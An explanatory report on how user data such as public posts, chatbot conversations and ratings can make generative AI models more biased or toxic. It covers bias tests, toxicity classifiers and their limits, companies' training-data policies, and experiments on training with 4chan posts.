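# How user data can make generative AI more biased or toxic

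## What user data, bias and toxicity mean, and how they are measured

Generative AI systems, which write text or make pictures on request, learn from material that people have produced, and they take in more each time someone uses them. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) asked four widely used language models for advice on negotiating a job offer, for candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for the men, by an average of $1,594 in one model and $15,915 in another, and ranked remote work and parental leave higher for the women.

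Two kinds of user data probably shaped those answers. One was the candidate's name, a single word in the request. The other was the vast amount of human writing the companies had used to train their models, in which women and parental leave often appear together.

User data means anything people post, type, rate or upload that reaches a model, whether or not they meant it for that use. A forum comment from 2012 counts if a web crawler copied it into a training set. So does a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, or a CV pasted into a chat window.

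Toxicity is language that insults, threatens, demeans or expresses hatred, as judged by people or by a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people according to group, including stereotypes. A reply that calls the user an idiot is toxic but not necessarily biased. Advising a woman to ask for flexible hours is courteous, and is evidence of bias only if an otherwise identical man is advised to ask for stock options. Text can also be both biased and toxic without using rude words. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence claiming that a group was "bred to be good at sports and entertainment" and for little else, which several classifiers of the time rated harmless.

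### How a language model learns and answers

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets most of these weights. During pretraining, a program goes through a huge collection of text, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely in that position.

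Suppose "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times as often as by "he" in the training text. A model that predicts well will give "she" roughly nine times the probability. Training does not distinguish a rule of grammar from a prejudice, because both are regularities that improve prediction. The finished model has no access to the text itself, as OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* explains, but its weights store the relationships it learned.

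Post-training is the later stages of training that turn this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers and then on preferences between answers. The second step often uses a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and it also changes the weights. User data can enter at more than one of these stages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of data: the public internet, material from partners, and information that "our users, human trainers, and researchers provide or generate".

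When the model answers, its weights stay fixed. It reads its context, which is everything placed in front of it before the reply: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and any stored memories. Then it produces one token at a time, each conditional on all that came before:

P(reply | weights, context) = P(token 1 | weights, context) × P(token 2 | weights, context, token 1) × …

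User data can make a toxic or biased reply more probable by changing the model's weights or its context. A change to the weights affects everyone who uses that model for as long as it is in service. A change to the context affects one session, or one account if the product stores the material for later.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested the effects of the prompt and the model's weights separately. The researchers gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no post-training, the first halves of sentences and had it continue each one 25 times. With the same weights, the model produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of harmless openings and 88% of toxic ones. The researchers then changed the weights and kept the openings the same. Further training on toxic web documents raised the figure for harmless openings from 48% to 77%, while further training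 on non-toxic documents instead lowered it to 23%. These percentages are specific to models of that era, but both effects are large, and each can occur without the other. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a much bigger model, also found that the toxicity of a continuation closely tracked the toxicity of the prompt.

Training data and context often work together. A woman's first name in the context lowers a salary recommendation only because the weights already link such names to lower pay. A conversation is context while it lasts, but it becomes training data if the company later retrains the model on it. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay this way in 2016.

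The main routes are these.

| What people supply | What it changes | Whose replies it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and pictures | Weights, in pretraining | Every user's |
| Conversations with a chatbot | Weights, if the developer retrains on them | Every user's |
| Ratings of answers | Weights, in post-training | Every user's |
| Datasets that a customer uploads | Weights of that customer's version | Users of that version |
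| Messages, documents and photographs in a session | Context | That session's |
| Stored memories and personal details | Context | That account's, session after session |
| Earlier model output, itself shaped by user data | Weights of a later model | Users of the later model |

The last row applies to commercial AI training. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists synthetic data, meaning data that a program generated, alongside public, partner and user-provided material.

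### Paired tests for bias

A biased reply may look fine on its own, so researchers look for bias by comparing replies. They send a model the same request twice, changing only a name or a stated group, and repeat this many times because a model can answer the same question differently on each run.

Born and colleagues sent 80,000 requests in their main experiment, in which each model suggested a salary and then ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. The salary gap was between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations depending on the model, so the suggestions for men and women overlapped heavily even where the averages differed by thousands of dollars. The odds that a model ranked parental leave higher for the woman were 2.26 to 1, while stock options tended to rank higher for the man. To check whether these differences reflected a stereotype, the researchers had 500 American adults rate each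 of the 25 items as belonging to a breadwinner or a caregiver. The gender differences in the models' rankings followed those ratings closely (a rank correlation of −0.71). An earlier study, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), also found lower salary suggestions for women, as well as for people of color and people of Hispanic origin.

Results from everyday chatbot use look much milder. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed real opening messages to ChatGPT with different user names. A language model then compared the paired answers and marked those that reinforced a harmful gender stereotype. In a random sample of English messages, the rate was below 0.1% of pairs for every model. It was higher for requests that left the model room to invent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, exceeded 2% when asked to write a story.

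These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gender stereotypes have no bearing on most chatbot requests but can easily influence a salary negotiation. The two teams also counted different things. Eloundou and colleagues counted pairs of responses that looked harmful side by side, but an average can shift modestly across thousands of pairs even when readers would find hardly any of them sexist.

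The same OpenAI study gives some idea of which stage of training the bias comes from. Before the reinforcement learning stage of post-training, which uses preferences to steer the model, GPT-4o mini answered the query "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants when the user was called Melissa, and about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was called Anthony. After that stage, it answered 11 to both. Eloundou and colleagues point out that one pair proves nothing, but across the four models and the tasks they compared, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after this stage than before it. Much of the bias a model learns in pretraining therefore doesn't appear in the answers users see.

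Name tests miss some kinds of bias. Because they hold the message constant, they cannot detect a model that responds worse to the way a particular group writes, or to the subjects that group tends to ask about. Born and colleagues also used only stereotypically White names. Someone must also decide which differences are harmful. Suggesting an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name might be a stereotype, or it might happen to suit the user. In the OpenAI study, the automatic judge's ratings matched human ratings less closely on race than on gender.

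### Prompt sets and the toxic response rate

Toxicity is easier to count, at least in principle. The usual measure is the toxic response rate, the percentage of a model's replies to a given set of inputs that a classifier or a person judges toxic. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the inputs, so researchers share standard sets of them.

RealToxicityPrompts, the source of the GPT-2 figures above, is the best-known set of prompts for measuring toxicity. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one with a toxicity classifier. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became the 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 of which were toxic.

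RealToxicityPrompts reported two statistics that later papers copied. The first, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest classifier score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts, so it describes the worst case. The second is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Neither statistic is the share of individual continuations that are toxic, though the second is easily mistaken for it. If every prompt carried the same risk, a figure of 50% on the second statistic would mean that only about 2.7% of continuations were toxic, because 1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ is roughly 0.5.

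ToxiGen focuses on toxic language that does not rely on swear words. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, and 98.2% of the statements contain no slur or profanity. They built the dataset to train and test classifiers, and developers have since also used it to prompt models. The benign half matters as much as the toxic half because many classifiers had learned to treat any mention of a minority group as a sign of toxicity.

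### What a classifier misses

Nobody can read millions of replies, so nearly every large-scale measurement of toxicity relies on a classifier and is affected by its errors. Researchers describe those errors with precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually toxic, and recall, the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags.

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimus*, who studied chatbots fine-tuned on toxic conversations, published both numbers for the classifier behind their measurements of offensive replies: 91.27% precision and 59.93% recall. Take 1,000 replies of which 100 are toxic. The classifier catches about 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 6 harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 6.6% where the truth is 10%. In general:

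measured rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

Cheruvu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this balance because they would rather understate toxicity than report toxicity that isn't there. That is a defensible choice for showing that an effect exists, but a poor one for showing that a model is safe. (The researchers call the toxic response rate the "response toxicity rate".)

Recall can be far lower than 60%. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labeled about 10,000 messages that people had sent to an open chatbot and found 7.1% of them toxic. Perspective API, then the standard toxicity classifier, had a precision of 90.9% on these messages but a recall of only 2.7%. In 1,000 such messages, 71 would be toxic and the tool would find about two. Anyone relying on it would have estimated that 0.2% of the messages were toxic, less than a thirtieth of the labeled rate. OpenAI's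 moderation tool reached 11.7% recall. HateBERT, an academic classifier, flagged far too many messages. It caught 77.3% of the toxic ones, but only 6.3% of what it flagged was toxic.

Those are 2023 versions, and most such tools had been trained on public comments, which were unlike these messages. People ask chatbots questions and give them orders, and a polite request for something vile does not look like an insult in a comment thread.

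Recall varies with the kind of harm, which can distort comparisons between models in a way that a uniformly low recall would not. Cheruvu and colleagues tested Perspective API on three subtler kinds of toxic exchange. It detected 84% of those in which the reply went along with a toxic message, 51% of those in which the reply voiced a biased opinion, and 20% of those in which the reply ignored signs of distress such as thoughts of self-harm. Two models could therefore produce harmful replies equally often and still get very different scores, with the better score going to the model whose harmful replies were harder to detect.

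### The two-community misogyny study

*Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) tested whether a general toxicity classifier could detect misogyny. The researchers fine-tuned language models on posts from two Reddit communities, one more misogynistic than the other. The classifier could not meaningfully distinguish the two models' output, so its scores did not show that one source of training data was worse. A general toxicity score combines all kinds of hostility, and a model can express contempt for women without the insults and swear words that raise that score.

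The study covers only two communities, and its results are preliminary, according to its subtitle. Still, the result is a good reason not to rank how harmful sources of user data are by a single toxicity score.

### Perspective API and its closure

Many measurements of toxicity in AI systems rely on Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The service is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31 as its last day and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February.

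Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, including 61 that grade language models with it and 29 that use it to filter training data. Their review also describes several problems with its scores. Jigsaw's published definition says a toxic comment must be both uncivil and likely to make others leave the conversation, but its instructions to the people who labeled the training examples required only one of the two. The tool scores each text in isolation, so "I agree" gets the same score after a recipe as after a racist joke. It gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also flags African-American English too readily, which is a serious problem when developers use it as a filter.

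Jigsaw also retrained the model behind the service without giving the new versions numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, cutting the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark suite.

Hartmann and colleagues worry most about circularity, where the same tool selects the training data and then grades the model trained on it. The GPT-2 experiment is circular in this way, because Gehman and colleagues used Perspective both to sort the documents and to score the continuations. I would not dismiss the result, because the three authors who checked a sample of GPT-2's output by hand agreed with the tool on 80% of it. But any toxicity that Perspective cannot detect would have been missed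 in both the documents and the continuations.

The likely substitutes do not remove these problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service at any time while keeping the same label. Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, takes its definition of harmful content from a prompt that each research team can write for itself. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a fixed baseline for old results, but after December nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new model's replies. Toxicity figures from different years and different classifiers are therefore hard to compare reliably. Differences within one study are more reliable if the same version of the same classifier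 scored every model and the models fail in similar ways.

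## Which user data is used for training, and how much of it is toxic

Anyone who uses a consumer chatbot is probably supplying training data unless they have changed a setting. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

Companies may train on more than typed messages. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* refers broadly to users' "content", and its *What if I want to keep my history on* says that sharing is on by default for both free and paying individuals. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* includes uploaded files, photos, videos and shared screens. xAI, which makes Grok, may use prompts, searches and anything else a person submits (xAI, 2025). According to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), Meta may train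 on questions to its chatbot and on photos people take with its smart glasses as part of an AI query.

Microsoft, according to its help page, trains on Copilot conversations, including images and files, and on data from Bing searches and ad clicks. In an earlier version of that page, Microsoft promised not to train Copilot's models on uploaded files, whatever the user's privacy settings. Defaults can change quickly, so a description of a company's practices may be out of date within a year.

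Before a policy change in 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary consumer chats only if users had turned the setting on. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, presents the change as a choice that each user makes at signup or in a pop-up. Existing users had until October 8 to decide, and the terms covered only new or resumed chats and coding sessions. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use the data unless the user turns the setting off. Both descriptions are accurate, but the default matters a great deal when many people click through a pop-up without reading it.

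The table summarizes the consumer terms. The OpenAI retention figure comes from ABC News' 2024 article *Don't want chatbots using your conversations for AI training?*, and the others, except those in Meta's row, come from the companies' own pages.

| Company | How a user refuses | Retention | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Switch off training in settings, or use a temporary chat | 30 days for temporary chats | Business and API accounts, unless they opt in |
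| Anthropic | Switch off training in settings | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Work, government, education and API accounts |
| Google | Turn off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to three years for chats that human reviewers see | Live audio and video, unless the user opts in; work and school accounts may have different terms |
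| Meta | In late 2024, only users in Europe and Brazil could refuse | Meta does not use deleted chats and posts for later training | Private WhatsApp conversations |
| xAI | Switch off "Improve the model", or use Private Chat | Up to 30 days after deletion, with some exceptions | Business and enterprise customers |
| Microsoft | Switch off model training in settings | 18 months by default | Work accounts, Microsoft 365 subscribers, under-18s, signed-out users and six countries |

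xAI has since changed its name. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, which the company updated on October 12, 2026, cover Grok under the new name, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, was still quoting a clause in November that lets logged-in users choose whether their content trains models.

### What an opt-out leaves in

Opting out usually applies only to future conversations, and OpenAI, Google and xAI also make an exception for feedback. If someone who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback, including any files in them. A rating can therefore add a conversation to the training data, as well as showing which answers people like.

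Microsoft does not train on signed-out users' Copilot conversations, while xAI may keep their content anonymously and, in some regions outside the EU and UK, gives them no way to opt out. Google reserves the right to turn chats into anonymized data for improving its services, regardless of a user's Gemini settings.

Business data is a much smaller source. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft exclude it by default, and Google publishes a separate privacy hub for business, education and public-sector customers. The conversations available for training therefore come mostly from people using these tools in their own time or on personal accounts at work.

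### Public posts and licences

Companies that own a social network have another large supply of user data. Meta stated in 2023 that it had trained its generative AI features on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos and text. On May 27, 2025, it began using public posts and comments from adults in Europe who had not objected (Fortune, 2025). Meta gave "legitimate interests" as its legal ground, which does not require asking each person for consent (PPC Land, 2025).

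X (formerly Twitter) may give xAI its users' public posts, profiles, engagement data such as reposts, and conversations with Grok. Users can turn this sharing off or make their accounts private. The Swiss data protection authority (FDPIC) investigated the practice and accepted it because X had offered an opt-out since July 16, 2024. Sharing was still the default for Americans in 2026, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026).

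Other developers can obtain posts through a licence. Reddit has such an agreement with Google. The Verge Today reports that Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers had accessed the site more than 100,000 times without a licence. Morris (2024) reported that from November 15, 2024, X would let outside "collaborators" train on user data unless users opted out. In June 2025, X barred developers from using its posts to train large models. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API*, interprets the ban as a way to protect the value of the posts and perhaps sell access to chosen partners.

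Licensing posts does not make them less toxic, since a licence only settles who may use them and on what terms. Reddit's communities differ widely, as the misogyny study in the previous section illustrated, so the effect of licensed Reddit data on a model depends on which communities' posts the buyer keeps.

### What companies disclose about filtering

Most of the filtering that companies describe is meant to protect privacy, and it leaves in insults that contain no personal information. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training sets, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. Microsoft removes names and addresses and blurs faces in uploaded images. When Meta collected public web pages for its 2023 models, it left out certain sites that often share personal information.

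Two companies also mention harmful content. Before pretraining, xAI applies quality filters and removes material it does not want its models to learn from, such as violent content. Microsoft applies "rigorous content filtering" to Copilot's training data. Neither company names its classifier, gives the threshold or reports how much it removes, so readers cannot estimate from these statements how much toxic content remains. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave xAI 0 for explaining how users learn that their data helps build the model.

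Filtering out all rough language would also defeat part of the purpose of training on user data. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives colloquial phrases and local references as examples of what its models can learn from conversations. Swearing is colloquial too, so a filter has to distinguish friendly swearing from hostile swearing.

### Toxicity in published chat collections

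The companies' terms give no toxicity rates for their users' chats. The best public evidence comes from researchers who ran their own chatbots and published the conversations.

WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers offered free access to these models through a public website to users who agreed to have their chats collected and released. They scored every message and reply with both Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool.

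| Share of WildChat turns flagged | User turns | Assistant turns |
|---|---|---|
| By Detoxify | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| By OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| By at least one of them | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| By both | 3.7% | 2.5% |

Both classifiers flagged 3.7% of WildChat's user messages as toxic, while at least one flagged 10.5%. They agreed on little more than a third of the flagged messages, so the choice of classifier makes a large difference even within one dataset.

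LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is another collection of a million conversations, with 25 models. It comes from a demonstration site for the open model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations. The WildChat paper reports that when the tool was applied to each turn separately, it flagged 3.1% of user turns and 4.1% of assistant turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The figure for conversations is higher because one flagged turn flags the whole conversation.

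In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the tool flagged the models' messages more often than the users' messages. This may be because many of the 25 models were open models with relatively weak safety training. Length may also contribute, since a long reply to a short request contains more text that the classifier could flag.

These percentages could be too low or too high. The ToxicChat messages came from the same Vicuna demonstration, and the version of OpenAI's tool that Lin and colleagues tested missed most of the toxic ones, which suggests the automated rates are too low, perhaps by a wide margin. But the tool also flags sexual content, violence and self-harm, and sexual content was the largest category in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Much of what the tool flags isn't toxic in the sense used here, since an explicit love story, for example, doesn't have to insult or demean anyone.

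Nor do these rates measure social bias, since a classifier that reads one turn at a time cannot compare replies to different groups.

### The November 2026 study of swearing

A more recent analysis by the company Searchable found that about a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. It drew wide press coverage in November 2026, including Cawley (2026), *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*. Some reports call it a survey, but Searchable analyzed message logs rather than asking people about their behavior. The sample was 8 million messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, according to 24 Канал's Ukrainian report, *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*.

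The third is a share of people, and the share of messages may be tiny. Suppose everyone sent 300 messages that year and each message had the same chance *p* of being abusive. The share of people who were abusive at least once would be

1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰

which reaches one third when *p* is about 0.14%, or roughly one message in 740. Real users differ in temper and in how much they write, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the Searchable result could be true of a body of messages that is almost entirely polite.

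The causes of the abuse are more useful for thinking about training. Chatbot failures, such as ignoring instructions, inventing answers or misunderstanding the request, preceded 52% of the hostile messages, according to the Taiwanese report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026). Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. Abusive users got their problem solved 24% of the time, compared with 35% for other users. That gap doesn't prove that swearing makes answers worse, because people are more likely to swear when a problem is already going badly.

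NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reported that men used 33% more derogatory language than women, and 葉 adds that people aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24. A company that trains on conversations therefore receives more hostile language from some groups of users than from others.

### From chat logs to a training set

The important measure for a model is the percentage of its training set, or of the conversations in it, that contains toxic or biased material. None of the figures above gives that percentage for a commercial model.

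One reason is that the datasets come from different groups of people. WildChat's users agreed to have their chats published in return for free access without an account, and some may have come because they could stay anonymous. Chatbot Arena attracts people who enjoy testing models, including with requests that a model should refuse. Commercial training data instead comes from account holders who did not opt out. People with something embarrassing to say may be more likely to opt out or use a temporary chat, which would make the training data less toxic than the full logs.

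The exception for feedback could have the opposite effect. Most hostile messages in the Searchable study followed a failure by the chatbot, when users are also likely to press thumbs-down. At OpenAI, pressing thumbs-down makes the conversation available for training even if the user has opted out, so angry conversations may be overrepresented in the data a company can use. The size of either effect is unknown.

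How much filtering lowers the share of toxic conversations depends on the classifier's recall. If 50 of 1,000 conversations are toxic, a filter with the roughly 60% recall and 91% precision that Cheruvu and colleagues reported would remove 30 toxic conversations and about 3 harmless ones. That would leave 20 toxic conversations among 967, lowering the toxic share from 5% to 2.1%. With the 11.7% recall of OpenAI's tool on ToxicChat, about 44 toxic conversations would remain, or around 4.5%. Companies also select conversations for quality or subject before training, which could raise or lower the share further.

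How the developer uses a conversation matters as much as which conversations it keeps. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token, so an insult in a forum post is something it learns to write. When developers fine-tune an assistant on conversations, they commonly count only errors on the assistant's replies. The quantity that training reduces can be written as

loss = −Σ mₜ × log P(token t | all earlier tokens)

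where mₜ is 1 if token *t* belongs to a reply by the assistant and 0 if it belongs to the user. With this mask, the model still reads the user's insult as context but gets no direct training in producing it. It learns how to answer.

Suppose a user writes "you useless idiot, that's wrong" and the assistant calmly corrects its mistake. A classifier would count the conversation as toxic, but it is a good training example if training masks the user's turns, because the model then doesn't learn to write the insult. If the assistant had insulted the user back, the example would be harmful with or without the mask. For masked training, WildChat's toxicity rate of 6.6% for assistant turns is therefore a better starting point than its 10.5% for user turns. The share of abusive messages to which the assistant responded badly would be a better measure than either.

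A company can also replace the reply before training. Google has human reviewers mark responses as low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve its models. A hostile conversation that goes through this process can teach the model to stay civil. OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves by "further training on the conversations people have with it", but does not specify whether it trains on the users' words, the original replies or corrected ones.

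## Public posts and pictures in pretraining

Public posts reach models mostly through pretraining, usually without anyone correcting them first.

### From a web page to a training set

A program called a crawler first collects posts by following links and saving the pages it finds. Other software removes menus, advertisements, duplicates and spam, along with text that the developer's filters mark as poor or harmful. The developer mixes the remaining text with books, code and other sources, splits it into tokens and starts training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces text that outsiders add to other people's web pages as it passes into the crawl, through the filters and into a model's replies. Text can drop out at any stage, so posting something online does not guarantee that a model will learn from it.

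Most developers filter pretraining data lightly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) says the usual method is to remove a small amount of harmful content with simple rules, such as blocking particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the removal of near-duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" material, and leaves detectors tailored to individual harms for later. A post that expresses contempt for a group in clean language could pass all of these filters.

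Estimates of how much harmful text remains in a web collection depend partly on how the text is scored and which cutoff is used. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) graded a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents graded 3 or higher held 5.5% of the tokens. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective API to score C4, a widely used collection of web text, for toxicity. Removing every document that scored above 0.95 eliminated 2% of the data, while a cutoff of 0.5 eliminated 24% and a cutoff of 0.3 eliminated 39%.

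The share of pretraining data that comes from posts varies widely between models. In the data compiled by Longpre and colleagues, forums, social media and other conversations made up half the pretraining data for Google's LaMDA and PaLM, but only 2% for Meta's first LLaMA. Users can also shape a training set without writing any of it. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from web pages linked in highly ranked Reddit posts, so Reddit users helped choose its contents by voting.

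### Why prediction reproduces a hostile tone

Most people write fairly consistently. Someone who opens a post with a sneer will probably continue in that tone, and a language model can predict the next word better if it detects the tone. Minder and colleagues use "persona" for the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's writing. They cite a hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas because working out who is speaking makes the text easier to predict.

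The idea can be written as a weighted average over kinds of writer:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(writer | text so far) × P(next word | writer, text so far)

Suppose 5% of posts come from hostile writers, who use an insult as the next word 20% of the time, while everyone else does so 0.2% of the time. After a neutral opening, a model that predicts well gives an insult a probability of about 1.2%. If hostile writers are 20 times as likely as others to produce a particular opening, the chance that its writer is hostile rises to 51%, and the probability of an insult rises to about 10%. Doubling the share of hostile writers to 10% would nearly double the probability of an insult after the neutral opening, to 2.2%, but would raise it only to about 14% after the other opening. These numbers are invented, and real models don't keep a list of writers, but the calculation shows why GPT-2 produced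 toxic text so much more often after toxic openings than after harmless ones.

Bias can arise in the same way even when the prompt contains no rude words. If most posts that mention a group come from people who dislike it, the group's name is a clue that the writer is hostile. The model then shifts its predictions toward a hostile writer's opinions and answers a neutral question with a stereotype.

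On this view, post-training makes one polite and helpful persona much more likely but leaves the others in the weights. Experiments can test whether it would be better for the model never to have read the hostile posts, and the best one had a surprising result.

### Training on 4chan

The anonymous forum 4chan is close to a worst case among sources of public posts. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, further trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on several years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He then used bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, to post thousands of messages on the same board in its usual style. The stunt showed that a model can learn to write like a forum's users. But the last stage of GPT-4chan's training used only 4chan posts, while commercial developers mix posts with a great deal of other text.

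In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such mixtures by training Olmo-1B, a fully open model with about a billion weights, from scratch on C4 and posts from 4chan's politically incorrect board. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points but kept the amount of clean C4 text constant, so the training set grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

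The researchers then drew 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. In models that received no further treatment, adding 10% 4chan data raised the score from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Next they tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was an instruction to be respectful. Two others were the usual steps of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes, without changing its weights.

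| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

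After every treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model, but the size of this reversal varied a lot. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap was only about two points, and I wouldn't base a training policy on a difference that small. After preference training, the 4chan model scored less than half as high as the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts.

Much of that gap arises because preference training lowered the clean model's score by only 1.5 points, compared with 33 for the other model. Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a general set of rated answers. A commercial developer would probably train longer and use examples chosen to prevent abuse. If better post-training could also bring the clean model's score down to 13, the toxic posts would no longer offer an advantage, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could.

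With preference training, scores were best (lowest) at 10% or 15% 4chan data, depending on the prompt set. At 20%, they rose to 29.3 and 16.0, still below the clean model's.

### Why toxic posts may make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Inside a language model, a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The researchers measure how badly one concept overlaps with others by its entanglement,

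Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to every other, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another.

The first experiment used a toy model that had to store 12 features in only four dimensions. Features with few examples in the training data were highly entangled. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell toward the average for the other features, about 0.8. Something similar could happen to toxicity when training data is heavily filtered. If a model has seen little toxic text, its internal direction for toxicity may lie close to the direction for a harmless concept, such as informal speech or talk about minorities. Training against toxicity would then also disturb that concept.

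To look for the same effect in Olmo-1B, the researchers recorded the activity of each of the model's 384 attention heads (small components of the model) as it read toxic and benign ToxiGen statements. They trained a simple linear classifier on each head's activity to tell the two kinds of statement apart. In the model with 25% 4chan data, the classifiers were more accurate by about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The average difference was small, but the difference was larger among the best heads, and steering acts on only the best 30.

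This evidence supports the explanation better for steering than for preference training. Steering works directly on the directions that the classifiers find, so cleaner directions should help it. Preference training changes the weights without using those directions, and Li and colleagues did not show that less entanglement is why it worked so well.

Steering can also harm a model in ways that a toxicity score doesn't measure. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 2.6 but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65.

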